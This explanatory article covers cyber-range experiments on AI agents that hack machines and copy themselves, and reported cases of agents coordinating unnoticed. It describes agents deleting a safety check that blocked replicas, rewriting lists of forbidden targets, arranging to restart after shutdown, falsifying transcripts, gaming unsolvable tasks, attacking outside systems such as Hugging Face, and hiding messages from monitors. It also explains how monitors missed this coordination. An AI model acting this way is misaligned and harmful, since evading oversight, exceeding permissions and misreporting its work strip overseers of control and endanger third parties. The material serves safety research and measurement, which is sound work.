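# Hidden coordination and cyber-range measurements of how AI agents spread

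## What does a cyber range measure when AI agents are released into it?

A cyber range is an isolated network of real or virtual machines built for attack and defence tests. Organisations train security staff on ranges, and the *cyber range* entry from NIST, the US standards institute, describes a safe "sandbox" for realistic exercises. Researchers now also use ranges to test AI agents. An agent here is a program in which a large language model repeatedly picks an action, carries it out on a computer and reads the result. In some tests the agent can copy itself from machine to machine, and the researchers measure how far the copies spread.

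The counts matter because an agent spreading across other people's computers would be hard to stop, since somebody would have to find and disable every copy. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a Palisade Research study, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluation group METR all treat self-replication as a key capability in scenarios where people lose control of AI. But a count taken on an artificial network can be too low if researchers miss some of the ways the copies help each other, or too high if the network makes such help unusually easy.

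### Why the network is isolated

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, describes its ranges as simulated networks of hosts, services and vulnerabilities. A host is a machine on the network, such as a server, an office computer or a connected camera. A vulnerability is a flaw or careless setting that lets an intruder in, such as an out-of-date program or an unchanged default password. In most of the ranges discussed here, the builders planted the vulnerabilities. In AISI's ranges, the agent starts with access to the network, so the results don't cover breaking in from outside.

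Isolating a cyber range protects people outside the test. In July 2026, AISI found that agents had acted against real people and organisations during a cyber exercise with live internet access. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of the exercise, in which testers had deliberately left the internet on so that agents could download tools. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against outside targets, including an attempt to slip malicious code into a public software project. Nobody had told the agents to do this, and none tried to break out of the machines that held them. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases.

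Closing the network off also helps with measurement, because the researchers know how many hosts there are and can inspect each one when the run ends. It also makes the range somewhat less realistic. An agent cannot fetch software packages from the internet, so the builders have to supply a substitute. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), a local store served packages to a self-copying agent on a network of 33 hosts. Such a store is an example of shared infrastructure, meaning services that many agents can reach. Other examples are a store of passwords and a pool of processors.

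### How an agent spreads

To spread from one host to another, an agent has to find a host it can reach and work out what is running there, gain access by exploiting a weakness, and then install and start a copy of itself. The copy can then repeat these steps without human help.

A replica is a working copy of an agent running on a host that the agent has taken over. Files on a disk are not a replica, and Air and colleagues counted a success only when the copied model answered requests on its new machine. Spread, or propagation, is growth in the number of hosts running replicas. Security people call software that spreads like this a worm. Older worms carried a fixed set of break-in methods, so patching those few flaws stopped them, whereas an agent can work out a method for each host it encounters.

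Many well-known tests don't measure spread. AISI's 32-step corporate range, The Last Ones, tests whether a single agent can carry out one long attack on a simulated company network. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* scores the agent by the number of steps it completes, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* records the first full completion, in 3 of 10 attempts, in April 2026. AISI's *RepliBench*, from 2025, consists of 20 evaluations of the separate skills that replication needs, such as obtaining computing power or setting up a copy on a new machine. AISI notes that a model that fails some of these evaluations probably can't replicate, but that passing all of them doesn't show that it can.

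### What the researchers count

Experiments on spread report some mixture of the following.

- Hosts reached: how many hosts end up running a replica. The number of hosts broken into is usually larger, because some installations fail.
- Success per attempt: the share of tries that work. It depends heavily on which tries go into the denominator. Air and colleagues give 19% for one openly downloadable model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which is 9 successes in the 47 runs where the model did not refuse the task. Over all 124 runs the same 9 successes come to about 7%. The lower figure is the natural one for asking what happens when somebody simply starts the model, and the higher one for asking what it can do once it cooperates.
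- Time to reach half the network, which Guan and colleagues put at about five days. Defenders care about this figure because it tells them how long they have to notice and to patch.
- Generations of copies. The original agent is generation zero, its copies are generation one, and their copies generation two. Air and colleagues call each such step a hop, and followed one chain for three hops across rented machines on three continents in 2 hours 41 minutes.
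- Whether the agents coordinated, and if so by what means.

Coordination, the last item on that list, needs different evidence from the rest. Hosts, success rates, hours and generations are outcomes, while coordination is a claim about how the agents achieved them. A researcher can find out whether a host runs a replica by inspecting the host. Guan and colleagues did this because their agent could rewrite its own code, which made its logs untrustworthy. This is an external check, meaning one that the agents don't control and that doesn't rely on their logs. It can establish how many replicas there are without showing whether one of them used something that another had left behind. To show that, the researcher must have recorded the right traffic and must be able to recognise a message in it.

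A count of compromised hosts can be correct while the explanation for it is wrong, and the right explanation is needed to predict whether the result will hold on another network. Suppose a replica that attacks a certain host succeeds one time in three. If three replicas each try once, independently, they compromise the host with probability 1 − (2/3)³, about 70%. Suppose instead that only two replicas try, but the first leaves a note if it fails, which raises the second's chance to 55%. They compromise the host with probability 1 − (2/3 × 0.45), which is also 70%. Someone who counted only compromised hosts would see no difference between the three independent replicas and the cooperating pair. On a network with nowhere to leave a note, however, the independent replicas would still succeed about 70% of the time, while the pair's chance would drop to 1 − (2/3)², about 56%.

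### Coordination, and the chance of noticing it

Agents coordinate when they act on information from one another, or on a shared expectation, so that their actions fit together. For example, two friends who lose each other in a crowd and both walk to the station clock have coordinated without exchanging a word. A complete record of messages could therefore still miss some coordination.

A channel is any means by which one agent's action can carry information to another. A bag on a train seat is a channel because it shows the next passenger that the seat is taken, even though neither was designed for that purpose. Agents have already used channels that their testers did not set up. AISI reports that during the July 2026 runs, one agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In them, it offered to collaborate with other agents working on the same challenge and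 explained how to reuse accounts it had left there. Later agents found the messages and used what they described.

Hidden coordination is coordination that those running the test did not record, notice or report. The term implies nothing about whether the agents meant to hide it. The GitHub messages, for instance, were public. AISI reviewed the runs because of an alert about data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had no monitoring built to watch the evaluation as it ran.

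When a search finds no coordination, how reassuring that is depends on the search's sensitivity and coverage and, if researchers read only a sample of the records, on the sampling frame. Sensitivity is the probability that a detector flags coordination when it is present. A smoke alarm that sounds in nine fires out of ten has a sensitivity of 90%. Coverage is the share of all relevant activity that the collected records contain. Even a sensitive detector misses activity outside those records, just as an excellent alarm in the kitchen is no help with a fire in the attic. The sampling frame is the set of records from which researchers draw their sample, and the sample provides no evidence about anything outside it. A poll drawn from a phone book, for example, leaves out people with no listed number.

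A lower bound is a figure that the true value cannot be below, given stated assumptions. If there are forty cars in a car park, at least forty people drove there, assuming nobody brought two. Without that assumption, forty is no longer a lower bound. People who call a cyber-range result a "floor" are claiming a lower bound, usually without stating the assumptions it depends on.

### A floor, or an inflated figure?

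The argument for treating a cyber-range result as a lower bound on the real danger is that researchers can report only the communication channels they thought to record. Agents on a shared network have many others, such as file names, the timing of requests, and the load on a shared processor. The published result omits any cooperation these channels make possible, and defenders who block only the reported channels will leave the rest open. By this argument, the real danger is probably greater than the result suggests.

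The opposite claim is that published range results overstate how far the same agents would spread elsewhere, because some of the spread depends on cooperation, which is unusually easy in a range. Identical copies with the same goal sit on one network, read from and write to the same services, and work for days without anyone deleting what they leave for each other. Real networks have barriers between departments and between companies, they may lack a convenient common store, and an administrator may wipe a machine at any moment.

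These claims can both be true. The testers might overlook a channel that exists only because they built it into the range. Their explanation of how the agents spread would then be incomplete, and their count of hosts would overstate how many the agents would reach outside the range.

AISI has also used the word "floor", but to describe the models' capabilities. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (December 2026) covers tests on a harder range named Zero Energy, which has no intentionally planted route to compromise. With safeguards switched off, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. AISI said the findings "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling" because the models' novel behaviour suggested abilities beyond those it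 had observed, as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This reasoning does not support a claim about channels nobody saw.

The same test also shows how easily a range can give agents an unintended advantage. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI found and published the error. A similar error in a service that several agents share could help them cooperate, and would be harder to spot.

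### What the risk depends on besides

Even if the dispute about coordination were settled, the risk to real networks would still depend on things that a range does not measure, including how common vulnerable hosts are. The same agent could do great damage on one network and little on another where fewer hosts are vulnerable. The reason is the same as in epidemiology, where an outbreak's growth depends on how many new cases each case produces. Suppose, for illustration, that a replica can try ten hosts before someone removes it, and succeeds against a third of the vulnerable ones. If every host is vulnerable, each replica produces about 3.3 new ones and the spread accelerates. If one host in twenty is vulnerable, each produces about 0.17 and the outbreak dies out. The outbreak grows only if more than three hosts in ten are vulnerable.

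If defenders remove replicas twice as fast, so that each gets five tries, the break-even point rises to six hosts in ten. AISI says its earlier ranges are easier targets than real environments because they lack active defenders and don't penalize an agent for setting off alerts. Zero Energy added automated protection on its machines but still had no security team to respond. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that a model could evade a capable security team.

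Air and colleagues distinguish capability (whether a system can replicate if it tries) from propensity (whether it seeks to), and they measured only capability. They prompted their agents to break in and copy themselves, so the success rates apply once somebody has decided to give that instruction. They also distinguish people who deploy a worm deliberately from agents that replicate on their own initiative. For evidence about the agents, they cite a different kind of experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2025), in which more than half of the models tested attempted to replicate under operational pressure.

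## What have the spread experiments found, and what did they leave out?

The fullest evidence on how far AI agents can spread comes from Guan and colleagues, a team led from the University of Toronto, who released a worm on an imitation company network. They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, starting every run with a single agent on one machine. On average, the worm reached 20.4 of the network's 33 hosts. Palisade Research and a group at Fudan University have studied the narrower question of whether an agent can set up a working copy of a whole AI model on another machine.

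### A worm on 33 hosts

The imitation network, FakeCorp, had 20 ordinary Linux machines, five more that stood in for machines with powerful graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run large language models), four Windows machines, and four small devices such as a printer and a camera. The team planted at least one weakness in each. The weaknesses were published software flaws or bad practices such as default passwords. The agent started with no information about the hosts. It used an openly downloadable model from 2025 that fits on one GPU, without extra training.

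The researchers followed each host through three stages.

| Stage | Average hosts per run | Share of all 33 hosts | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identified the weakness | 31.3 ± 1.7 | 95% | |
| Agent gained administrator control | 23.1 ± 3.9 | 70% | 74% |
| Agent started a replica | 20.4 ± 3.2 | 62% | 88% |

Guan and colleagues write that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but that figure is the second row divided by the first. The worm exploited 70% of all 33 hosts on average. A set-up mistake also made one host impossible to break into in ten of the 15 runs, so the worm did slightly better against the hosts it could attack than these averages suggest.

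The first row is the least certain. An agent could list several suspected weaknesses, and a separate language model judged whether the real one was on the list. The team reports no error rate for that judge. The other two rows are based partly on inspections of the hosts.

The worm reached its seventh generation of copies in two runs, and the average was 5.1 generations, but most individual attacks failed. The team reports that 44% of attempts to take over a host succeeded, while its host-by-host results add up to 337 successes in 996 attempts, or 34%. The 44% may leave out attempts in which the agent never found the weakness. Agents found it in 82% of attempts, and counting only those would raise the host-by-host rate to about 41%, which is closer to the team's figure.

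Repeated attempts made up for many of the worm's failures. One host withstood 23 of 34 attempts, but the worm took it over 11 times in the 15 runs because replicas kept coming back to it. Another host fell on all 15 attempts, and a third on only one attempt in 54. In about two-thirds of the failures at this stage, the agent correctly worked out what to attack but wrote faulty attack code. A model that was better at programming would presumably fail less often.

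Three hosts had flaws that became public only in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The team let the agents look up published information about these flaws, and the agents gained administrator control in 41 of 67 attempts.

The 88% in the last row is due in large part to the software around the model. The model kept making mistakes when it tried to install a copy on its own, so the researchers wrote tools for the routine parts and left the model to deal with whatever went wrong.

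Guan and colleagues acknowledge that FakeCorp favoured the worm. Every host was vulnerable, no antivirus or other active defence was running, and every host could reach every other, which they call a worst case. They also handicapped the worm by giving it no means of hiding itself. They think their main finding holds despite these limits: an agent can work out its own attacks, copy itself and run on stolen processors. That seems right as a claim about what is possible, but it gives no reason to expect 62% on a real company's network, where fewer hosts may be vulnerable.

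### The cooperation the team built in

The replicas worked as a group because the researchers programmed them to. Before attacking a host, an agent reserved it through a coordination service so that two agents would not attack it at once. Each new replica received its parent's knowledge of which targets remained, and agents could recognise and skip hosts that other replicas had already taken. Passwords that an agent found went into a shared store, and replicas on other machines could use them moments later. Agents on machines without a GPU sent their requests to the model on a machine that had one, or elsewhere if that machine was overloaded or down.

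The team designed and described all of this, so none of it is hidden coordination. But the average of 20.4 hosts is the result for a cooperating group. Guan and colleagues report no runs with the sharing switched off, so we can't tell from their averages how many hosts the same agents would have reached if each had worked alone. They credit the worm's resilience to replicas making fresh, independent attempts on difficult hosts. Each replica did reason afresh, but the replicas drew on the same passwords. They could also interfere with each other. Some attacks failed because the target had stopped responding properly, probably after an earlier agent's attempt.

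The host-by-host results allow a rough estimate of how much the shared store of passwords could have contributed. On five of the 33 hosts, the planned way in was a password that an agent had to find elsewhere. The researchers linked several hosts this way to test coordination across the group. Over the 15 runs, agents took control of those five hosts 58 times, or about four per run out of an average of 23 hosts taken. Some of those four might have been taken without sharing, since one agent could find a password and use it itself. However, three more hosts required a reused password for the later step to administrator control. The estimate also leaves out other kinds of cooperation.

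In one run, which the team excluded from its results, the worm spread much faster once the store held better passwords. The researchers had accidentally packaged a configuration file with the worm, and the file contained the management passwords for the FakeCorp hosts. An agent found them and shared them with the other replicas. After 80 hours the researchers stopped the agents by hand, but they missed one that still had the passwords, and the worm spread through the network again.

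A lone agent with those passwords would also have spread quickly, so this run doesn't isolate the effect of sharing. It does show that a channel the researchers knew about could carry information they never meant the agents to have. Guan and colleagues say that passwords of this kind appeared in no other run they report.

### One pool of processors for 15 runs

A worm like this would normally have to run its model on the machines it captured. The researchers had 30 GPUs and wanted to run 15 copies of FakeCorp at once, so they put all 30 into one pool outside the imitation networks. When a replica needed the model, it sent a request to its parent, and each parent passed the request up the chain to the first machine, which contacted the pool. Each run could have roughly ten requests in progress at a time. Guan and colleagues compare this to a worm that has already captured a few GPU machines.

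In the main runs, a replica was a copy of the agent program, and the model behind it ran somewhere else. In a separate test, the team gave an agent the administrator passwords for the five GPU hosts, so it didn't have to break in, and had it install the model, start it, and launch a replica that used it. This full replication worked in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). Launching a replica that relied on an existing model server worked in 30 of the 32. With so few attempts, the 68.8% rate is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 82%.

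The researchers argue that the pool did not inflate the number of hosts the worm reached, because a replica that fails to set up its own model can fall back on one that is already running. They accept that the spread times may be optimistic, since an attacker who started with a single GPU could hit a bottleneck.

But in a seven-day experiment, it is hard to separate how fast the worm spreads from how many hosts it reaches. The worm took about five days to reach half the network and gained roughly four more hosts in the last two days. If slower processing had delayed it by two days, it would have finished the week with fewer hosts, even if it would have caught up after the experiment ended.

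The pool might also explain the shape of the growth. When every new copy works at full speed, an outbreak should accelerate at first, but this one grew at a roughly steady rate and then slowed. Guan and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the shrinking number of hosts and the difficulty of those that remained, but they don't explain the steady start. One possible reason is that the replicas in a run were sharing about ten places in the queue, so additional replicas added little reasoning. If so, a worm that captured many GPUs could accelerate in a way this experiment could not have shown. Heavy use of the pool in one run could also have slowed another, so the 15 runs may not have been completely independent.

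### Why the team inspected the hosts

Each agent sent its plans, commands and results to a central database. The team distrusted these logs because agents edited their own code. Some rewrote a list of addresses they were forbidden to attack. In other cases, a safety check stopped a new replica from starting, and the parent agent found and removed the check. The most important containment was outside the virtual machines, and the agents did not breach it.

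After each run, a separate program logged in to every host with its own credentials and looked for running agents and for traces of agents that had started and later stopped. A second program connected to the access point that the worm had left on a compromised host and tested how much control it gave. The published counts include only hosts on which the logs and the inspections agree. A false log entry therefore could not add a host to the total by itself, but a host missing from the logs might be left out. A count that doesn't depend on the agents' own reports also helps in working out whether a missed channel makes a result too high or too low.

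The team still relied on the logs for the order of events, including which agent attacked which host and when. Any evidence of replicas helping each other would therefore come largely from records that the agents could alter.

### Copying the model itself

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research required an agent to include the model's own files in what it copied. These files contain the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and came to about 119 GB for the largest model in the study. A basic test had one machine for the agent and one as the target, both simulated on the same server. The target ran a website with a single easy weakness and no defences, and the prompt told the agent where to find it.

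The researchers tested openly downloadable Qwen models, Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT models. The table gives each success rate both over all runs and excluding runs in which the model refused.

| Model controlling the agent | Model it copied | Success without refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72.5%) |
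| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | itself | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | itself | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | itself | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0 of 85 | 0 of 127 |
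| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | itself | 0 of 25 | 0 of 26 |

Air and colleagues describe Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on one GPU, as matching GPT-5.4. Both models succeeded in 33% of runs without refusals, but over all runs Qwen3.6-27B succeeded more often, 27% of the time against 15%. All these rates are imprecise. GPT-5.4's 33%, for example, comes from 12 successes in 36 runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 20% to 50%.

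In the Claude and GPT rows, the agents had to copy a Qwen model rather than themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their models' weights private, so the agents had no access to them, and the researchers supplied the Qwen files. When Opus 4.6 succeeded, the new machine ran Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. Any further copying would depend on that model, which is much worse at it, so the 81% rate covers only the first step.

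The researchers use the Claude and GPT results to estimate how well open models might do once they catch up. This is sensible, but it assumes that more capable open models will be no harder to move and start than this one.

Among the Claude models, the success rate rose from 6% for Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% for a model released in February 2026. Nearly all of that improvement was in the steps after the break-in. Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but produced only two working replicas.

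The test of the open models used two agents. The first broke in, then started the second and gave it the password and the instruction to copy the model. The researchers split the work this way so that a single agent would not run out of working memory, but the handoff was a weak point. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B gained full control of the target in 30 runs but started the second agent in only 15 of them.

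For the chain across three continents, the team rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They started Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian machine with one prompt, and each copy attacked the next machine in that order. Each target had a different weakness. The researchers had configured every machine so that the next target always appeared under the same name, so the agent didn't have to find it. They ended the experiment while the last copy was still working.

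One completed chain isn't enough to estimate a success rate, but the team also ran many tests of single steps on simulated machines. Excluding refusals, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B made a working copy in 9 of 47 runs at the first step, 10 of 114 at the second and 6 of 94 at the third. If the model had one try at each step and the steps were independent, it would complete all three about once in a thousand attempts. A real worm could try again after a failure, and the model that completed the rented-machine chain did better at the first step, so its chances were probably much higher.

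Outside the laboratory, an agent would also have to find its targets. Few machines on the public internet have a suitable GPU, and Air and colleagues think that finding ones that are reachable and vulnerable is probably the main obstacle to this kind of spread. They did not test this step, though Palisade has published a simulator of a worst-case outbreak, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. The agent would have an advantage in speed, since each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, whereas companies typically took ten days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 industry report that the researchers cite.

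### Copying without breaking in

The Fudan group began by testing only the copying step. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) reported that 11 of the 32 models they tested copied themselves, including some with only 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They disagreed with OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had tested GPT-o3-mini and Gemini on related tasks and judged the risk of self-replication to be minimal.

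In this test, the agent already had access to the machine that received the copy. Air and colleagues report that one model, Qwen2.5-32B, succeeded 70% of the time. That figure is best compared with the 68.8% from the worm team's separate test, where the agent also started with the passwords it needed. In Palisade's test, a larger and newer Qwen model succeeded 19% of the time, but it also had to break into the machine, so its lower rate doesn't show that it was worse at copying. In more recent experiments, the Fudan group has had models hack into remote machines and copy themselves there.

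### Did anyone look for unplanned coordination?

Of these experiments, the worm study gave agents the most opportunity to coordinate in ways nobody had planned, because many replicas were active on one network for days. Guan and colleagues do not report looking for such coordination, or how likely they were to detect it if it occurred.

The team did notice other behaviour that nobody had asked for. Besides the edits to the safety check and the list of forbidden addresses, agents in two runs arranged for a replica to restart if somebody shut it down. A researcher can spot behaviour like this by reading one agent's log. To spot two agents cooperating through, say, a file name, they would usually have to compare the two agents' logs and know what to compare. The team didn't list unplanned cooperation among its surprises, but that is weak evidence that none occurred. The central database would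 be the obvious place to look for such cooperation, but for now only the research team can use it, because its records could help somebody build a real worm.

Palisade's tests gave agents less opportunity for contact with each other. Most involved one target and one or two agents, and the researchers scored each run on eight milestones, from finding the website to getting an answer from the copied model. None of these concerns contact between agents, so the scores cannot be used to estimate how often such contact would be detected. The chains offered more opportunity because each new agent started on a machine that its predecessor had set up. In the simulated version, the researchers saved the machine exactly as the earlier agent had left it and started the next step from that saved state, so the next agent had access to anything its predecessor had written to the disk.

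Air and colleagues did notice one unplanned use of an outside service. Some agents, most often those running on Opus 4.6, downloaded the Qwen weights from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, instead of copying them from the first machine. This means at least some agents could reach a site outside the test, though downloading a public file isn't coordination. The researchers have published their code and the records of their runs, so others can check whether the agents used outside services in other ways.

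In the 2025 Fudan test, an agent copied itself on a machine it could already access. It had no other agent to coordinate with until the copy was running.

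## Can agents coordinate without the testers noticing?

Agents at OpenAI coordinated without staff noticing for about two weeks in May 2026, and continued for most of the two months after staff first noticed. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents apart, but they left messages for one another on an internal company service. In July, hundreds of them used those messages to help break into Hugging Face, the public site for sharing models.

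This is the nearest real example of hidden coordination in a test, but the agents were not copying themselves from host to host. OpenAI started each one separately with its own task, so there was no replica count that the messages could distort. The May messages came from training runs, in which a model practises tasks and its developer adjusts it based on the results, while the July messages came from a set of separate cybersecurity evaluations. The case is useful mainly as evidence about the testers, because a well-resourced company had the messages on its own servers but did not understand what they had led to until 20 July.

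### From the first note to the break-in

Each agent worked in a container, a sealed-off software environment, and many had no direct access to the internet. To install software, they used an internal copy of Artifactory, a commercial package store. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that it had given the agents a shared login to this store. The agents could therefore use the store as a message board, leaving files for each other to read, without breaking into anything.

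An agent left the first message on 12 May, when its training task depended on a protein database file it could not reach. It reasoned that another agent might have the file, so it left a note in the store naming the file and adding "upload if found!" By the next day, other agents exploring the store had found notes like this and started writing their own. By 26 May, agents had found a way onto the internet through the store, partly by using information on the board. Around the same date, an internal team saw an agent using the board and found cases of forbidden internet access. The agents kept using the board through June.

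ExploitGym is a collection of 898 tasks that test how well a model can exploit software flaws. On 26 June, some agents working on these tasks gained administrator control of the package store. The next day, a security tool flagged port sweeps, in which a program tries many network connections to see which ones get a response. Responders traced the sweeps to an ExploitGym evaluation and recognised that its agents were using the store as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

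A week later, the agents overloaded the store, and it went down late on 4 July. Responders discovered the administrator-level break-in on 5 July and took the store offline. On 6 July they brought a rebuilt store online, removed the shared login from new work and restricted the requests that agents could make. On-call staff had identified the message board nine days earlier, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about it or how much the communication mattered.

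Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. On 8 July, agents set up a new board on the rebuilt store, this time writing messages in folder names. The agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while the first board was in use. On 10 July, one of them posted working Hugging Face logins that it had found exposed on the web, and over the next three days agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems.

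Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Another internal alert on 19 July led responders to stop the evaluations. On 20 July they found Hugging Face logins among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion. OpenAI had now connected its agents to the intrusion, 69 days after the first note.

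### How large the second board became

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on the new board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. Between 8 and 13 July they posted over 70,000 messages and files, or more than 500 an hour. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

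The investigators independently confirmed the scale of the July activity, but they did not examine the May training runs or how OpenAI handled the incident. The account of what staff knew, and when, comes from OpenAI itself.

More than 50 agents joined the board within a few hours of the first message. One agent became an organiser and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the work assignments on the board. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work from the organiser, either directly or through others. The agents developed signals such as HOLD and STOP to avoid disrupting one another's work, but they still sometimes came into conflict.

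Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of success so that the others could learn from the results. The investigators think the group reached several milestones that no agent would have reached alone, but they can't say how much the coordination helped overall and how much it distracted the agents from their goals.

Most of the agents on the board were stuck and looking for ways to get a passing score anyway. No model has solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and some tasks are impossible because of design mistakes. OpenAI found that the 198 unsolved tasks, 22% of the total, made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the discussion the longer OpenAI let them work.

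Replicas in a spread experiment can get stuck too. In Guan and colleagues' imitation company, replicas compromised one host only once in 54 attempts, and they had seven days to keep trying. But OpenAI had trained its research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, whereas Guan and colleagues used an ordinary 2025 model small enough to run on one GPU. The OpenAI case is a good reason to search the records of spread experiments for unplanned messages, but much weaker evidence that the records contain any.

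### Not recorded, not noticed, not acted on

Published results can omit coordination between agents because nobody recorded it, because nobody noticed it in the records, or because somebody noticed it but nobody acted on it. All three failures occurred in OpenAI's case, and each has a different remedy.

Gaps in the records were probably the smallest problem. METR found that agents had also used other message boards and passed files to each other through outside services. Many transcripts had small gaps, partly because containers had reset. Still, the investigators estimate that the records they received held the great majority of the relevant activity. Some spread experiments may have less complete records. If a team keeps only host counts and a list of milestones, nobody can search for messages later.

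Failing to notice was more serious. For two weeks in May, the package store held notes in ordinary language that anyone who opened them could have read. A far larger board was just as readable and also went unnoticed between 8 and 19 July. The agents did not disguise any of this in their reasoning either. When one of them discovered the board, it wrote, "We've found other agents!" At the time, OpenAI used its automated monitoring of models' written reasoning mainly on internal coding work, and much less on training and evaluation.

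OpenAI has since extended that monitoring, and says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents openly discussed what they were doing. But OpenAI extended the system after studying this incident, so detecting it in hindsight is weak evidence that the system would catch agents that used a different channel or wrote down less of their reasoning.

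On 26 May and 27 June, people had already seen the board, so better detection would not have helped. OpenAI does not say why the on-call staff thought the run could continue. A plausible reason is that port sweeps are normal in a hacking test and nobody had told staff to treat messages between separate runs as an emergency. OpenAI is now drawing up rules that make unauthorised coordination between agents a reason to escalate. It also expects responders to pause the activity behind a serious alert if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

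Readers can't detect this last failure, because a paper that mentions no unplanned coordination looks the same whether the whole team saw nothing or one engineer saw something and never told the people writing the paper. Suppose the records contain 95% of the messages between agents, reviewers recognise half of those, and half of what they recognise reaches the authors. The paper would then reflect about 24% of the messages (0.95 × 0.5 × 0.5). Perfect records would raise this only to 25%, but if reviewers always told the authors what they found, it would double to about 48%.

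In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that one agent in its tests had left GitHub messages for others. The unsanctioned activity ran from 25 to 28 July before anyone noticed. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert, then reviewed all 122 using automated scans and expert readers. It is now auditing its older evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

### What set off the alarms

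None of the alerts in these two cases came from monitoring for coordination, with one possible exception. OpenAI's alerts came from port sweeps on 27 June, the failure of the package store on 4 July, and unusual identity-related requests involving the package store on 19 July. AISI's alert was about Tor traffic. The possible exception is the internal team's discovery of the board in May, since OpenAI does not explain what drew the team's attention.

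The testers discovered the coordination because the agents were also doing something that set off alarms. If the agents had quietly traded hints and done nothing else, those alarms would probably not have gone off.

Hidden coordination is even harder to detect on a cyber range. Replicas in a spread experiment are supposed to scan the network and break into machines, so testers learn nothing new from an alert for either and have to look for coordination directly.

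### How well does a direct search work?

The investigation at OpenAI was close to a best case. The investigators knew about the message board and had both its contents and the agents' reasoning. But they had about 1,300 transcripts to read, most of them extremely long. They handed much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's publicly available models, and used about $400,000 of computing credit in six days.

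Those reading agents made mistakes that took the investigators some time to catch. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart. A search for places where agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts flagged 96 transcripts, but METR later found several cases it had missed, including one involving the agent that had started the board. The investigators do not give an overall error rate, so the search's sensitivity is unknown, but it missed cases even though the researchers knew what they wanted to find.

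The investigation also had a conflict of interest, because GPT-5.6 Sol had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them about what it read, but they could not rule this out. A team that uses one model both to run its replicas and to check their transcripts would have the same problem.

The messages discussed so far were in more or less plain language, but recent studies find that agents can also form hidden channels. In an experiment in *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a monitor approved every final message between pairs of agents, yet the receiving agent worked out the sender's secret 98.8% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. The monitor judged each message separately and never saw the pair's earlier exchanges, so having it read more messages in the same way would not have helped.

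### A detector that looks for patterns

An alternative is to ignore what the messages appear to mean and look for statistical patterns across many of them. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, August 2026) proposes a detector of this kind. It is meant for places where agents from different companies meet, such as an online marketplace, and no company can look inside another's model. This black-box detector uses only what is visible outside the model: messages, tool use, and timing.

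Ghanem's example is an auction in which some of the bidding agents have secretly agreed who should win each round. Each bid looks reasonable on its own, so the detector would take measurements across many rounds.

- Whether something in an agent's messages predicts the outcome. If the wording of one company's bid regularly goes with a win for another company, the two may be connected.
- Whether it matters which agent did what. The detector shuffles the agents' identities many times and checks whether the real arrangement stands out from the shuffled ones.
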